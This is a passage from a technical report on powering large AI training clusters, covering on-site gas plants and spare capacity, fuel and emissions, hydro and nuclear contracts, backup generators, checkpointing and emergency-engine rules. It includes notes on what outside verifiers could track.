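A sudden stop requires more storage. Suppose a fault halts a job that was drawing 500 MW, and the turbines take six minutes to reduce their output evenly to match. The battery would have to absorb an average of 250 MW over those six minutes, or 25 MWh. With engines that could respond in seven seconds, it would have to absorb only about 0.5 MWh.

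Batteries also help turbines stay within their emission limits. The low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output, or about 35% with upgrades. Unless a battery absorbs the surplus power, a large drop in load can push a turbine below that level and sharply raise its emissions.

Developers are installing batteries that are large compared with their generators. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, told investors in July 2026 that its data-centre customers' batteries have, on average, half the power capacity of their gas plants. At Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, a 350 MW plant is to have batteries that can supply 339 MW for two hours.

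### Why a plant has more generators than it needs

Generators break down and need maintenance, so an off-grid site has to install spares. Suppose a site needs ten units, each unit is available 95% of the time, and failures are independent of one another. If it installs n units, the chance that at least ten are available is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to n

Here k is the number of available units, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. The table gives the result for up to four spares.

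| Units installed | Time with at least ten available | Hours a year with too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 3,515 |
| 11 | 89.8% | 893 |
| 12 | 98.0% | 171 |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 |

Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, which leaves about six hours a year without power. The site needs 14 generators to match that availability, so its installed capacity exceeds its load by 40%. An outsider who counts 1,400 MW of generators may therefore be looking at a data centre that needs only 1,000 MW.

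A site can have less spare capacity if it uses smaller units. If it needs 100 small engines instead of ten larger units, installing 114 gives it enough power about 99.94% of the time. The spare capacity falls from 40% to 14% because random failures average out better across more machines.

The result is sensitive to the 95% figure. In a maintenance example, Holbrook and colleagues assume an engine runs 8,000 hours a year, or 91% of the time. If each unit were available only that often, 14 units would supply enough power about 99.5% of the time, falling short for about 44 hours a year. Failures are also not fully independent, because one broken pipeline can stop every generator at the site, including the spares.

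Real projects have margins of roughly this size. Nebius has ordered fuel cells with 328 MW of installed capacity, of which the supplier guarantees about 250 MW, a margin of 31%. Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus for OpenAI, is to have 2.58 GW of piston engines for 1.4 GW of IT load. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the engines would exceed the facility's peak load by 32 to 54%.

Some operators may accept a smaller margin for training than for inference. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and can resume from it after an interruption. Thomas points out that a power failure delays training but leaves inference customers without a service.

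### Fuel and emissions

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity. In the United States, the usual unit is the British thermal unit (Btu), and a kilowatt-hour is equal to 3,412 Btu. A heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh therefore means an efficiency of about 34%. A plant with that heat rate and a constant output of 1 GW uses:

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 10,000 Btu = 240 billion Btu a day

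A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,040 Btu, so the plant burns about 0.23 billion cubic feet a day. The Hubbard figures give 0.20 billion cubic feet a day per gigawatt, because those engines are more efficient than the plant in this example.

At an illustrative price of $4 per million Btu, the plant would spend about $350 million a year on gas, or about 3% of the revenue that Thomas expects from a gigawatt of AI computing. An inefficient generator that arrives a year early can therefore easily be worth the cost of its extra fuel.

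Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the same plant would emit about 4.6 million metric tons a year. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), the research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site plants planned in the United States could emit 345 million tons of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 if developers complete all of them. That is 152 million tons more than if the data centres used the grid, where nuclear and renewable sources supply about 40% of the electricity.

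Gas plants also pollute the local air. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) estimated that 74 planned plants could release 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles.

### Colossus and Abilene

The first Colossus showed how quickly a developer could get power without waiting for the grid. Trailer-mounted gas generators began arriving in Memphis in June 2024, and the first chips were running by early September. The gas generators were a temporary source of power until the grid could supply the site.

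By mid-2026, the first Colossus and Colossus 2 together had 1,498 MW of gas turbines, three-quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found in operation at US data centres. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted nearly 60 turbines in satellite images, or about 25 MW each on average. xAI's use of temporary turbines has led to disputes over permits.

The permanent plant for Colossus 2 would have little spare capacity at the site's maximum load. Supplying 1,135 MW, the maximum at a PUE of 1.2, would take 39 of the plant's 41 turbines. If each turbine were available 95% of the time, at least 39 would be available only about 66% of the time. At 80% of that load, the site would need 32 turbines, and at least that many would be available more than 99.9% of the time. The site would therefore rely most on its grid connection when the whole cluster is running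 at full power.

Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI campus in Texas, relies more on the grid. Its developer, Crusoe, completed ten on-site turbines with a total capacity of 360 MW in January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW of IT capacity implies that the whole facility has a peak load of 990 to 1,150 MW, so these turbines could supply only about a third of it. The remaining 630 to 790 MW or so would have to come from the grid or more turbines.

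Crusoe plans to expand the on-site plant to about 1 GW so that OpenAI can start large training runs before the full grid connection is ready. Once the connection is complete and reliable, the turbines can become backup generators. A plant of that size could power most or all of the campus during a grid outage, which the first ten turbines could not do. S&P Global also lists Abilene among the data centres with large battery projects in operation or under construction.

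Holbrook and colleagues use an example to show that a site with a larger grid connection depends less on its own plant. A data centre needs 1,000 MW and has 1,200 MW of generators. If it can also import 1,000 MW from the grid, it can keep running at full load with all its generators stopped. If it can import only 250 MW, stopping the generators would force it to shut down 750 MW of its load or find that power elsewhere.

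### How much developers have built

Developers have announced far more on-site generation than they have built. Thomas counted 59 US data centres with plans for it in mid-2026 and grouped them by status.

| Status in mid-2026 | Data centres | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |

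Plants that were operating or under construction made up only 3.5% of the total. The table counts a plant as under construction only if work on the plant itself has begun, which gives 1.1 GW. Including plants at sites where work has begun only on the data centre's buildings raises the figure to about 7.8 GW. At Stargate Frontier, for example, five buildings were going up, but satellite images did not yet show any generating equipment.

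Even a permit is weak evidence that a developer will build a plant. The permit application for the Hubbard campus covers 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times the capacity that its contracted gas could run. In another Texas case, a developer got a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells in less than a month for a $900 fee.

Cleanview's later figures are much higher. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reported in November 2026 that Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, out of more than 115 GW planned. Thomas (2026) gives Cleanview's explanation in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, published in October. Operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report, he writes, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Cleanview had also begun to track every generating unit separately and update its records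 daily.

These ratios explain only part of the increase. Doubling the June figure for operating plants gives about 4 GW, so reaching 4.9 GW would take nearly another gigawatt within about a month. Quadrupling the June figure for plants under construction gives 4.4 GW under the narrow definition and 31 GW under the broad one, neither of which is close to 15.8 GW. Cleanview may have revised its June figures when it changed its method, and some of the increase may come from plants it had missed. In October, Thomas described a plant in West Jordan, Utah, as one of the largest in operation and said it had received almost no media attention.

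New construction probably accounts for much of the rest. In June, Thomas expected between 2.8 and 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year, including two 200 MW plants for Meta in Ohio. In September, Holbrook and colleagues said Stargate Frontier was about to start operating but did not say how much of its 2.58 GW would run at first.

BloombergNEF's count from early in the year is close to Cleanview's first figures. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that BloombergNEF had found 2 GW of on-site gas power operating worldwide, around 7.5 GW under construction and about 114 GW planned. The figure for capacity under construction is close to Thomas's broad figure, though the two counts cover different areas and dates.

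The totals for planned plants differ much more. By November, BloombergNEF had counted 181 GW worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Cleanview counted more than 115 GW in the United States at about the same time. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects, had counted 189 GW in the United States by the middle of the year, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026).

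Much of this capacity has no firm schedule. In July, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) listed 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants but matched only 56% of that capacity to a target date. Fermi America has announced up to 17 GW in Texas, but as of June it had no tenant, and satellite images had shown no noticeable construction for months.

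About 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to an estimate by Thomas repeated in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, about 35 GW of Cleanview's 115 GW would start operating. The true share could be lower because many developers have no customer, or higher because those with customers have much to gain from early power.

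### The queue for turbines

Turbine manufacturing capacity limits how fast developers can build the planned plants. Worldwide orders for gas turbines reached 130 GW in 2025, the highest level in 25 years, according to IEA figures in Dagens PS's *AI-boomen dammsuger världen på energi*. Data centres accounted for 21% of US turbine orders that year. In the first quarter of 2026, turbine orders for private data-centre plants exceeded those for the entire US grid.

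Data-centre developers compete with utilities for the same turbine production slots. By February 2026, manufacturers had told Cleanview that delivery could take five to seven years, and Holbrook and colleagues found in September that the first open slots were after 2030. Some buyers now pay others for an earlier place in the queue. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% above the turbine's original price, or 46% above it with all costs included.

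Some orders for gas turbines are speculative. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, but they describe buyers who have paid deposits on turbines without having a data centre to power. These turbines may therefore end up at a different site or with a utility.

The shortage has pushed developers towards equipment that utilities buy less often. The number of manufacturers with data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year, and many of the new ones make piston engines. INNIO, whose Jenbacher engines will power Stargate Frontier, plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is expanding its production of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

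Bloom Energy made about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year. Project Jupiter's order alone would take more than a year of the expanded output. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, with a total capacity of 1.21 GW, from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger aircraft and has no record in power generation. Boom expects to deliver the first turbines in 2027.

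## Supply from hydroelectric and nuclear plants

Many new gas turbines are years from delivery, so some AI companies buy power from existing dams and nuclear reactors. These plants emit very little carbon dioxide, and their owners can sell hundreds of megawatts in a single contract. A few contracts include a cable from the plant to the data centre, but most only set out who pays for electricity that flows into the public grid.

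### From falling water to megawatts

A hydroelectric plant lets water fall through a turbine that turns a generator. Its output is:

power = water density × gravity × flow × height × efficiency

Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared. With the flow in cubic metres per second and the height in metres, the result is in watts. A plant with a 50 m drop and 90% efficiency therefore needs the following flow to produce 100 MW:

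100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 9.81 × 50 × 0.9) ≈ 227 cubic metres per second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in 11 seconds. To supply Colossus 2 at its full load of about 1,135 MW, the same dam would need more water than the Rhine's average flow into the Netherlands. The flow needed falls in proportion to the height of the drop. At 500 m, 100 MW takes only 23 cubic metres per second, which is why mountainous countries such as Norway can get so much power from modest rivers.

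A run-of-river plant has little or no storage, so its output follows the river's flow. A reservoir plant holds water behind a dam, so its owner can choose when to generate power. Storing energy this way takes a lot of water. With a 50 m drop, each cubic metre yields about 0.12 kWh, so supplying 100 MW for a day takes nearly 20 million cubic metres. With no water flowing in, a lake of 10 square kilometres would fall by about 2 m a day, and each cubic metre would yield less as the drop shrank.

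If the river's flow halves for a three-month dry season, the run-of-river plant drops to 50 MW. The reservoir plant can stay at 100 MW only if it starts the season with about 0.9 cubic kilometres of usable water to replace the missing flow. Nordic rivers usually run lowest in late winter, when much of the water is held as snow, while rivers in the north-eastern United States run lowest in late summer. In a dry year, low flow can outlast the stored water in many reservoirs and reduce output.

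A site that uses hydropower therefore usually keeps a grid connection to cover dry months and maintenance. The grid also helps with the rapid swings in power demand during a training run. Hydroelectric turbines can change their output quickly compared with most power plants, but the water in the pipes has too much momentum for them to follow demand that rises and falls every second. An off-grid site beside a dam would need batteries to smooth these swings, as a site with gas turbines does.

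### Three ways to buy a plant's output

A cluster with a direct line gets electricity from the plant without using the public grid. If the plant stops, the cluster loses that supply at once and has to use backup generation, switch to a second connection or shut down.

A cluster can also be near a plant but draw its power from the grid that the plant feeds. If the plant stops, other plants replace its power, provided that the lines into the area can carry enough. The operator may still want to be near the plant, because electricity is often cheap in places with large plants and few customers.

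An operator with a paper contract, such as Google's for the Kairos reactor in Tennessee, buys a plant's output for accounting purposes, while its data centres draw power from their local grids. If the plant stops, the operator may have to buy power at a different price or lose its claim to use clean energy, but its chips keep running.

### Clusters on hydropower

LUMI, a European supercomputer, is housed in a former paper mill near dams in Kajaani, Finland. CSC, a computing centre owned by the Finnish state and universities, hosts it. Since January 2021, Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, has had a contract to supply CSC's data centre with up to 100 GWh of hydropower a year, certified by guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is an electronic certificate for one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the producer can sell it separately from the electricity.

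The contract is equivalent to an average load of 11.4 MW. The trade magazine DCD describes LUMI as a 7.1 MW project, which would use 62 GWh in a year of constant operation. In a presentation on the site, Robertsen gives the facility's capacity as 15 MW when fully built. At that load it would use 131 GWh a year, more than the contract covers.

Three hydroelectric plants stand on the river at Kajaani, according to LUMI (2023), a set of slides for visitors. The business park has a private industrial grid, which CSC says helped the data centre expand. LUMI's *Sustainable future* also lists a national grid connection on the site. The nearby national grid substation has a capacity of 1,000 MW, about 140 times LUMI's load. LUMI could therefore probably keep running if all three local plants stopped, and its claim to run entirely on hydropower depends on the certificates.

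The AI campus at Kvandal, near Narvik in northern Norway, is much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for 230 MW, a possible further 290 MW, and 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI never completed an agreement to use the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had instead agreed to rent 30,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips there, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment.

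Microsoft is due to start renting the additional chips in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. The supplier is Nscale, which rents out AI computing. Nscale originally shared the project with Aker, a Norwegian investment company, but now manages it alone, according to ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*.

The developers chose Narvik for its abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker to build Europe’s first*. These are advantages of the region rather than of one dam, so the campus will probably draw from the local grid. Limited transmission keeps prices low because the region cannot export all its surplus. It could also make the campus more dependent on nearby dams than a well-connected site would be, because the lines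 might not be able to bring in enough power if several dams stopped.

Google's agreement with Brookfield, an investment company that owns hydroelectric plants, is a larger paper contract. Brookfield (2025) announced in July that Google could buy up to 3,000 MW across the United States. The first contracts cover 670 MW from two Pennsylvania plants, Holtwood and Safe Harbor, and are worth more than $3 billion. They last 20 years, according to Utility Dive, and the companies will at first focus on two large grid regions in the eastern and central United States. Google's data centres can draw from those grids whether or not a particular dam is running.

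As with gas plants, these figures are capacities. If the dams averaged 40% of capacity over a year (an illustrative figure), the full 3,000 MW would provide an average of 1,200 MW, only slightly more than Colossus 2 would need at full load.

### The direct line at Susquehanna

A nuclear reactor's output does not depend on rainfall. Most reactors run near full power for 18 to 24 months, then stop for several weeks to refuel. A conventional reactor needs outside electricity to run its pumps and safety systems, even after it shuts down, so it has to stay connected to the grid. A cluster with a direct line to a reactor therefore also has an electrical path to the grid unless something blocks it. Much of the dispute over the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was about that path.

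Susquehanna has two units of 1,260 MW each. Talen Energy, its majority owner, developed a data centre campus next to the plant and connected directly to it. In March 2024, Talen announced that it had sold the campus to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which planned a 960 MW data centre there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*.

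The connection needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between US states. A 2023 agreement allowed the plant to supply the campus with up to 300 MW directly. In June 2024, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM had found that this was the highest limit the grid could accommodate without upgrades.

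FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) sets out the objections and the replies. The main opponents were Exelon and American Electric Power, which own utilities in the region. They argued that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying for it, costing other customers up to $140 million a year. At 480 MW and 98% use, the data centre would consume about 4.1 million MWh a year, so the claimed cost is up to about $34 per MWh.

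Susquehanna's owners replied that $140 million was what the local utility, PPL, would earn if it delivered the same power to the data centre. PPL had built nothing to serve the site, so it had no new costs to pass on to anyone else. This is a good answer on the cost of new power lines, but a weaker one on the cost of the existing grid, which other customers pay for, if the data centre also relies on that grid.

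An incident in November 2023 suggested that it did. One of the reactors had an unplanned outage, and the data centre drew power from the grid for several hours. Susquehanna's owners said that the other reactor should have supplied the data centre. They paid for the grid power and installed extra equipment, including an isolation breaker, which automatically disconnects the data centre if the plant's output fails.

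Exelon and American Electric Power argued that a data centre would depend on the grid even while the reactors were running. Nuclear plants do not normally adjust their output to follow changes in a customer's load, so other plants have to. PJM had told Maryland regulators that a data centre connected in this way benefits from the grid. Constellation, which owns other nuclear plants, replied that any such benefit goes to the generator and that a properly isolated data centre does not add to that benefit. However, if the site trained large models without batteries to smooth its power swings, the grid would have to absorb those swings.

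PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for problems in the region's electricity market, warned that prices and emissions would rise if all the region's nuclear plants made similar deals, because more expensive and more polluting plants would replace them on the grid. Experts for Susquehanna's owners answered that a data centre adds the same demand wherever it connects. That is true if the data centre would have opened anyway, but if a direct line lets it open years earlier, the extra demand also arrives earlier.

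FERC rejected the increase by two votes to one in November 2024. A grid operator that wants to depart from FERC's standard connection agreement has to prove that a particular site needs different terms. FERC found that PJM had not proved this for Susquehanna, because PJM had taken many of the terms from its own general guidance and other companies wanted similar deals. FERC did not decide the questions about cost and reliability. Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman, dissented and wrote that the decision would harm grid reliability and the country's lead in AI.

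FERC upheld its decision in April 2025 (Nuclear News, *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again*, 2025), and FERC (2025) lists an appeal to a federal court. The original 300 MW limit remained in force, and FERC began considering general rules for large electricity users beside power plants.

### From a direct line to the grid

Talen and Amazon changed the arrangement without waiting for the court. Their new contract, announced in June 2025, covers up to 1,920 MW through 2042, according to BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon*. Power Magazine reports that the reactors now send their power to the grid, and that PPL delivers electricity to Amazon's data centres across Pennsylvania. Talen told Utility Dive that the new arrangement did not need FERC's approval.

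The companies expected to switch the original campus to grid supply in spring 2026, during a refuelling outage. According to MarketBeat's automated summary, *Talen Energy Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Talen said in August that sales under the Amazon contract were increasing and that it preferred grid connections to direct lines for new deals. The increase in sales is consistent with a completed switch but does not prove that it happened.

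The new design makes Amazon less dependent on the reactors. If one unit stops to refuel, the other can produce 1,260 MW, which is 660 MW less than the contract's maximum. Amazon's data centres can keep running because the rest of the grid covers the difference.

Microsoft's contract for Three Mile Island has even less to do with the physical supply of any one cluster. Constellation is preparing to restart Unit 1, which it closed in 2019 and has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the 835 MW reactor's entire output for 20 years. The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival* reports that Microsoft needs the power for data centres in Pennsylvania, Ohio, northern Virginia and Chicago.

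The restart depends partly on a grid connection. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Earlier projections had put the restart as late as 2031, but Constellation now plans it for 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, completed its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported. Microsoft already runs data centres in the regions the contract is meant to serve, so those data centres can operate without this reactor.

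### What a known plant offers a verifier

The table compares what would happen to the computing in each case if the plant stopped, leaving aside backup generation.

| Buyer or cluster | Supply | Arrangement | If the plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Up to 100 GWh a year of hydropower | Certificates and a grid connection near dams | Probably keeps running |
| Narvik campus | 230 MW planned | Probably the local grid | Keeps running if other dams or power lines can cover the loss |
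| Google | 670 MW from two dams, up to 3,000 MW in total | Paper contract | Keeps running |
| Amazon, original Susquehanna design | Up to 300 MW | Direct line | Loses its supply when the isolation breaker opens |
| Amazon, new Susquehanna design | Up to 1,920 MW | Delivery through the grid | Keeps running |
| Microsoft, Crane | 835 MW, planned for 2027 | Paper contract | Keeps running |

Large dams and reactors are much easier to track than gas generators on trailers. The United States has about a hundred power reactors, all licensed by the NRC. FERC licenses most nonfederal hydroelectric dams and is considering new licences for Holtwood and Safe Harbor. A verifier could start with a list of these plants and look for large new electricity users beside them, although some of these may be cryptocurrency miners.

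Official filings can also reveal a direct line long before a cluster is running. In April 2021, nearly three years before Talen announced the sale to Amazon, PJM filed a document with FERC showing that Susquehanna planned to connect its reactors to large data centres. A filing in 2024 reduced one reactor's rights to supply the grid by 148 MW to account for the campus, which let outsiders estimate the planned load. But if contracts like Amazon's new one need no approval from FERC, this source may disappear as companies move away from direct lines.

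Many governments own such plants. The US government owns TVA, for example, and state-owned companies run China's largest dams. Ownership makes it easier for a government to restrict a private company's power supply. But if the government also runs the cluster, its ownership of the plant does not help a foreign verifier, because the government would control the records of the plant's output.

A direct line lets the plant's owner cut off one cluster without shutting down the plant. At Susquehanna, the isolation breaker could in principle do this while the reactors continued to supply everyone else. When power arrives through the grid, the local utility controls the equivalent switch, so an authority would have to order the utility to cut the power.

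A paper contract provides no such switch. It may not identify a particular cluster: Microsoft's contract for Crane, for example, is meant to serve data centres in several states. Once the reactor restarts, an order to shut it down would remove 835 MW from a grid that serves millions of people, but Microsoft's chips could keep running on power from other plants.

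## Backup generators and batteries

A cluster can keep running when the public grid fails if it has enough backup generation. Data centres usually combine batteries, which carry the load for minutes, with diesel generators, which can run as long as someone refills their tanks. Microsoft uses neither for the AI chips at one of its largest sites.

### What happens when the grid fails

The batteries respond first. They are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which sits between the incoming power line and the servers. Schneider Electric, which makes UPSs, gives typical settings for its equipment in conference slides from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which writes reliability standards for the grid. The UPS stops drawing grid power about 3 milliseconds after the voltage falls below half its normal level, and the batteries supply the servers instead.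 At the most sensitive settings, the UPS reacts when the voltage falls below 85% of normal.

UPS batteries store little energy relative to the power they deliver. Powering a 100 MW site for five minutes takes 100 × 5/60 = 8.3 MWh. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the batteries cover a brief disturbance or, in a longer outage, give a generator time to start. Some sites use a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel whose momentum keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

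Diesel engines usually need about 10 seconds to start and reach full speed. Before several generators can share a load, the control system must synchronise them by matching their voltage and frequency and lining up the peaks of their alternating current. Connecting unsynchronised generators would cause a damaging surge. Switches then disconnect the site from the grid and connect it to the generators, often in stages so that a sudden load does not stall the engines.

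How a data center returns to grid power depends on whether it has switched to generators. After a brief voltage dip, a UPS with Schneider Electric's typical settings waits one second and then moves the load back to the grid over about 10 seconds. Once a site has switched to generators, staff often have to reconnect it by hand.

| Step | Typical timing |
|---|---|
| Batteries take the load | About 3 milliseconds after the voltage drops |
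| Generators start | About 10 seconds |
| Generators synchronise and take the load | Within one or two minutes |
| Site needs its first fuel delivery | After one or two days |
| Site returns to the grid | About 11 seconds after a brief dip, often hours after a switch to generators |

The times for generators and fuel are rules of thumb from ordinary data centres. Few operators of large AI clusters publish their own.

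Data centres also switch to backup when the grid is still working. On 10 July 2024, a faulty power line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres there had controls that count dips and switch to backup after three within a minute. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at once and stayed off for hours, although the utility had not disconnected any of it.

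A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The sudden loss of load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM puts the overall transfer at about 3,800 MW. To the utility, this looked like a collapse in demand, although the data centres had switched to backup to keep their servers running. NERC expects to set standards in 2027 for how well data centres must stay connected through such disturbances.

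### How long the fuel lasts

A diesel generator burns about 0.07 US gallons per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to an efficiency of about 35%. For a 100 MW site running for 24 hours, the calculation is:

100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 MWh = 2,400,000 kWh

2,400,000 kWh × 0.07 gallons per kWh = 168,000 gallons

A large tanker truck carries about 8,000 gallons, so the site needs 21 truckloads a day. Data centres commonly store enough fuel for one or two days at full load, which would be 168,000 to 336,000 gallons here.

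The fuel is often in a tank beneath each generator. A site with 40 generators of 2.5 MW, each with a 5,000-gallon tank, holds 200,000 gallons and can run at full load without the grid for about 29 hours. If the operator shut down enough chips to cut the load to 10 MW, the same fuel would last nearly 12 days, although generators lose some efficiency at low load. A site with many users could therefore stop most of its work to keep one training run going.

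With regular deliveries, diesel could power an entire training run. The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s draws 41 MW, so it would need about nine truckloads of diesel a day, or 6.9 million gallons over 100 days. At an illustrative $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $28 million, or 28 cents per kWh, which is seven times the fuel cost of the gas plant in the earlier example.

Even that price might not make an operator stop. For a site with a PUE of 1.2, a year on diesel would cost about $2.9 million per megawatt of IT load, a quarter of what Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for each megawatt of GPU capacity. Fuel deliveries and engine wear are stricter limits. Colossus 2 at full load would need a truckload of diesel every six minutes, and manufacturers rate many standby engines for only limited use each year.

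### Why a training site may need less backup

Developers regularly save a training run's state, a practice called checkpointing, so a power failure erases only the work done since the last checkpoint. Each checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and the run's position in the training data. A checkpoint typically takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

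Saving too often wastes computing time, while saving too rarely means losing more work in each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint pauses the run for 30 seconds and a fault stops the run every three hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Each failure then destroys about seven minutes of work on average. Chips and network parts in a large cluster fail far more often than the grid does, so the operator needs checkpoints anyway, and using them to protect against power cuts adds almost no extra overhead.

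An unprotected outage therefore costs little. If a site has four grid outages a year that last 53 minutes in total, and each one also requires seven minutes of repeated work and 30 minutes of restarting, it loses about 3.4 hours a year. At the Nebius rate, that is about $4,400 per megawatt a year, far less than it costs to buy and maintain a megawatt of diesel generators. At a site that serves users, an outage also interrupts service to customers, unless the site can move their requests to another one.

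Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is the clearest documented case of a large AI site with reduced backup. *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a GPU fleet without on-site generation, UPS systems or duplicate power connections. Microsoft expects the site to have power 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates the IT load at 321 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, backing up the whole site would take about 150 diesel generators of 2.6 MW each, not counting spares.

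Microsoft attributes the decision to the reliability of the local grid, so the Atlanta site is only indirect evidence that checkpointing lets developers spend less on backup power. Microsoft's description also covers only the GPUs, so storage, network equipment and cooling may still have backup power.

Data centres conventionally use diesel generators for backup, as in Northern Virginia, where many data centres host cloud services. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, counted 10,500 diesel generators at data centres there, with a total capacity of nearly 27 GW. That is an average of about 2.6 MW per generator.

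These examples do not establish how backup differs between training and inference sites in general. The first Colossus, built for training, has 150 MW of batteries, but that power rating does not show how much energy they store. It is also unclear how many future sites could do without full backup. COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin, cites a projection that large-scale training will use nearly 80% of AI's electricity by 2030. But Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of AI computing power.

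### How many hours an emergency engine may run

US air rules hold emergency engines to looser pollution standards than engines for everyday use, and in return restrict when they can run. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not limit how many hours they run in emergencies. It limits nonemergency use, including tests and maintenance, to 100 hours a year, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025).

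| Use of an emergency engine | Federal limit per year |
|---|---|
| Power failure or other emergency | None |
| Operation under a federal emergency order | None |
| Testing, maintenance and other nonemergency use combined | 100 hours |
| Nonemergency use other than testing and maintenance | 50 of the 100 hours |

EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025) sets out the conditions under which an owner can use the 50 hours to support the grid for payment. The local grid operator must call on the engine to keep a local problem, such as an overloaded line, from interrupting supply. The power can serve only the site itself or the local network. The owner or grid operator must record who gave the instruction and which reliability standard it followed.

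EPA published this guidance in May 2025 and used a Duke Energy programme as an example. Duke can call on its customers' generators when it expects a local shortage, which reduces the risk of rolling blackouts. Sidley notes that the guidance is not binding. It clarified an existing allowance without adding hours. At the same time, EPA (2025) announced that it was evaluating "more substantive changes" to the engine rules.

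EPA's rules were once more permissive, allowing owners to run emergency engines for up to 100 hours a year for outage prevention, testing and maintenance combined. A federal appeals court struck down provisions for these engines, and its ruling took effect in May 2016, according to documents on EPA's *Technical Documents* page.

Permit applications often contain a much larger number, 500 hours, which agencies assume by default when they estimate the most pollution an emergency generator could emit in a year. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* notes that agencies can choose another figure if local outage records justify it. A permit based on 500 hours is therefore poor evidence that the operator expects to run its generators that long.

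### Emergency orders to run data-centre generators

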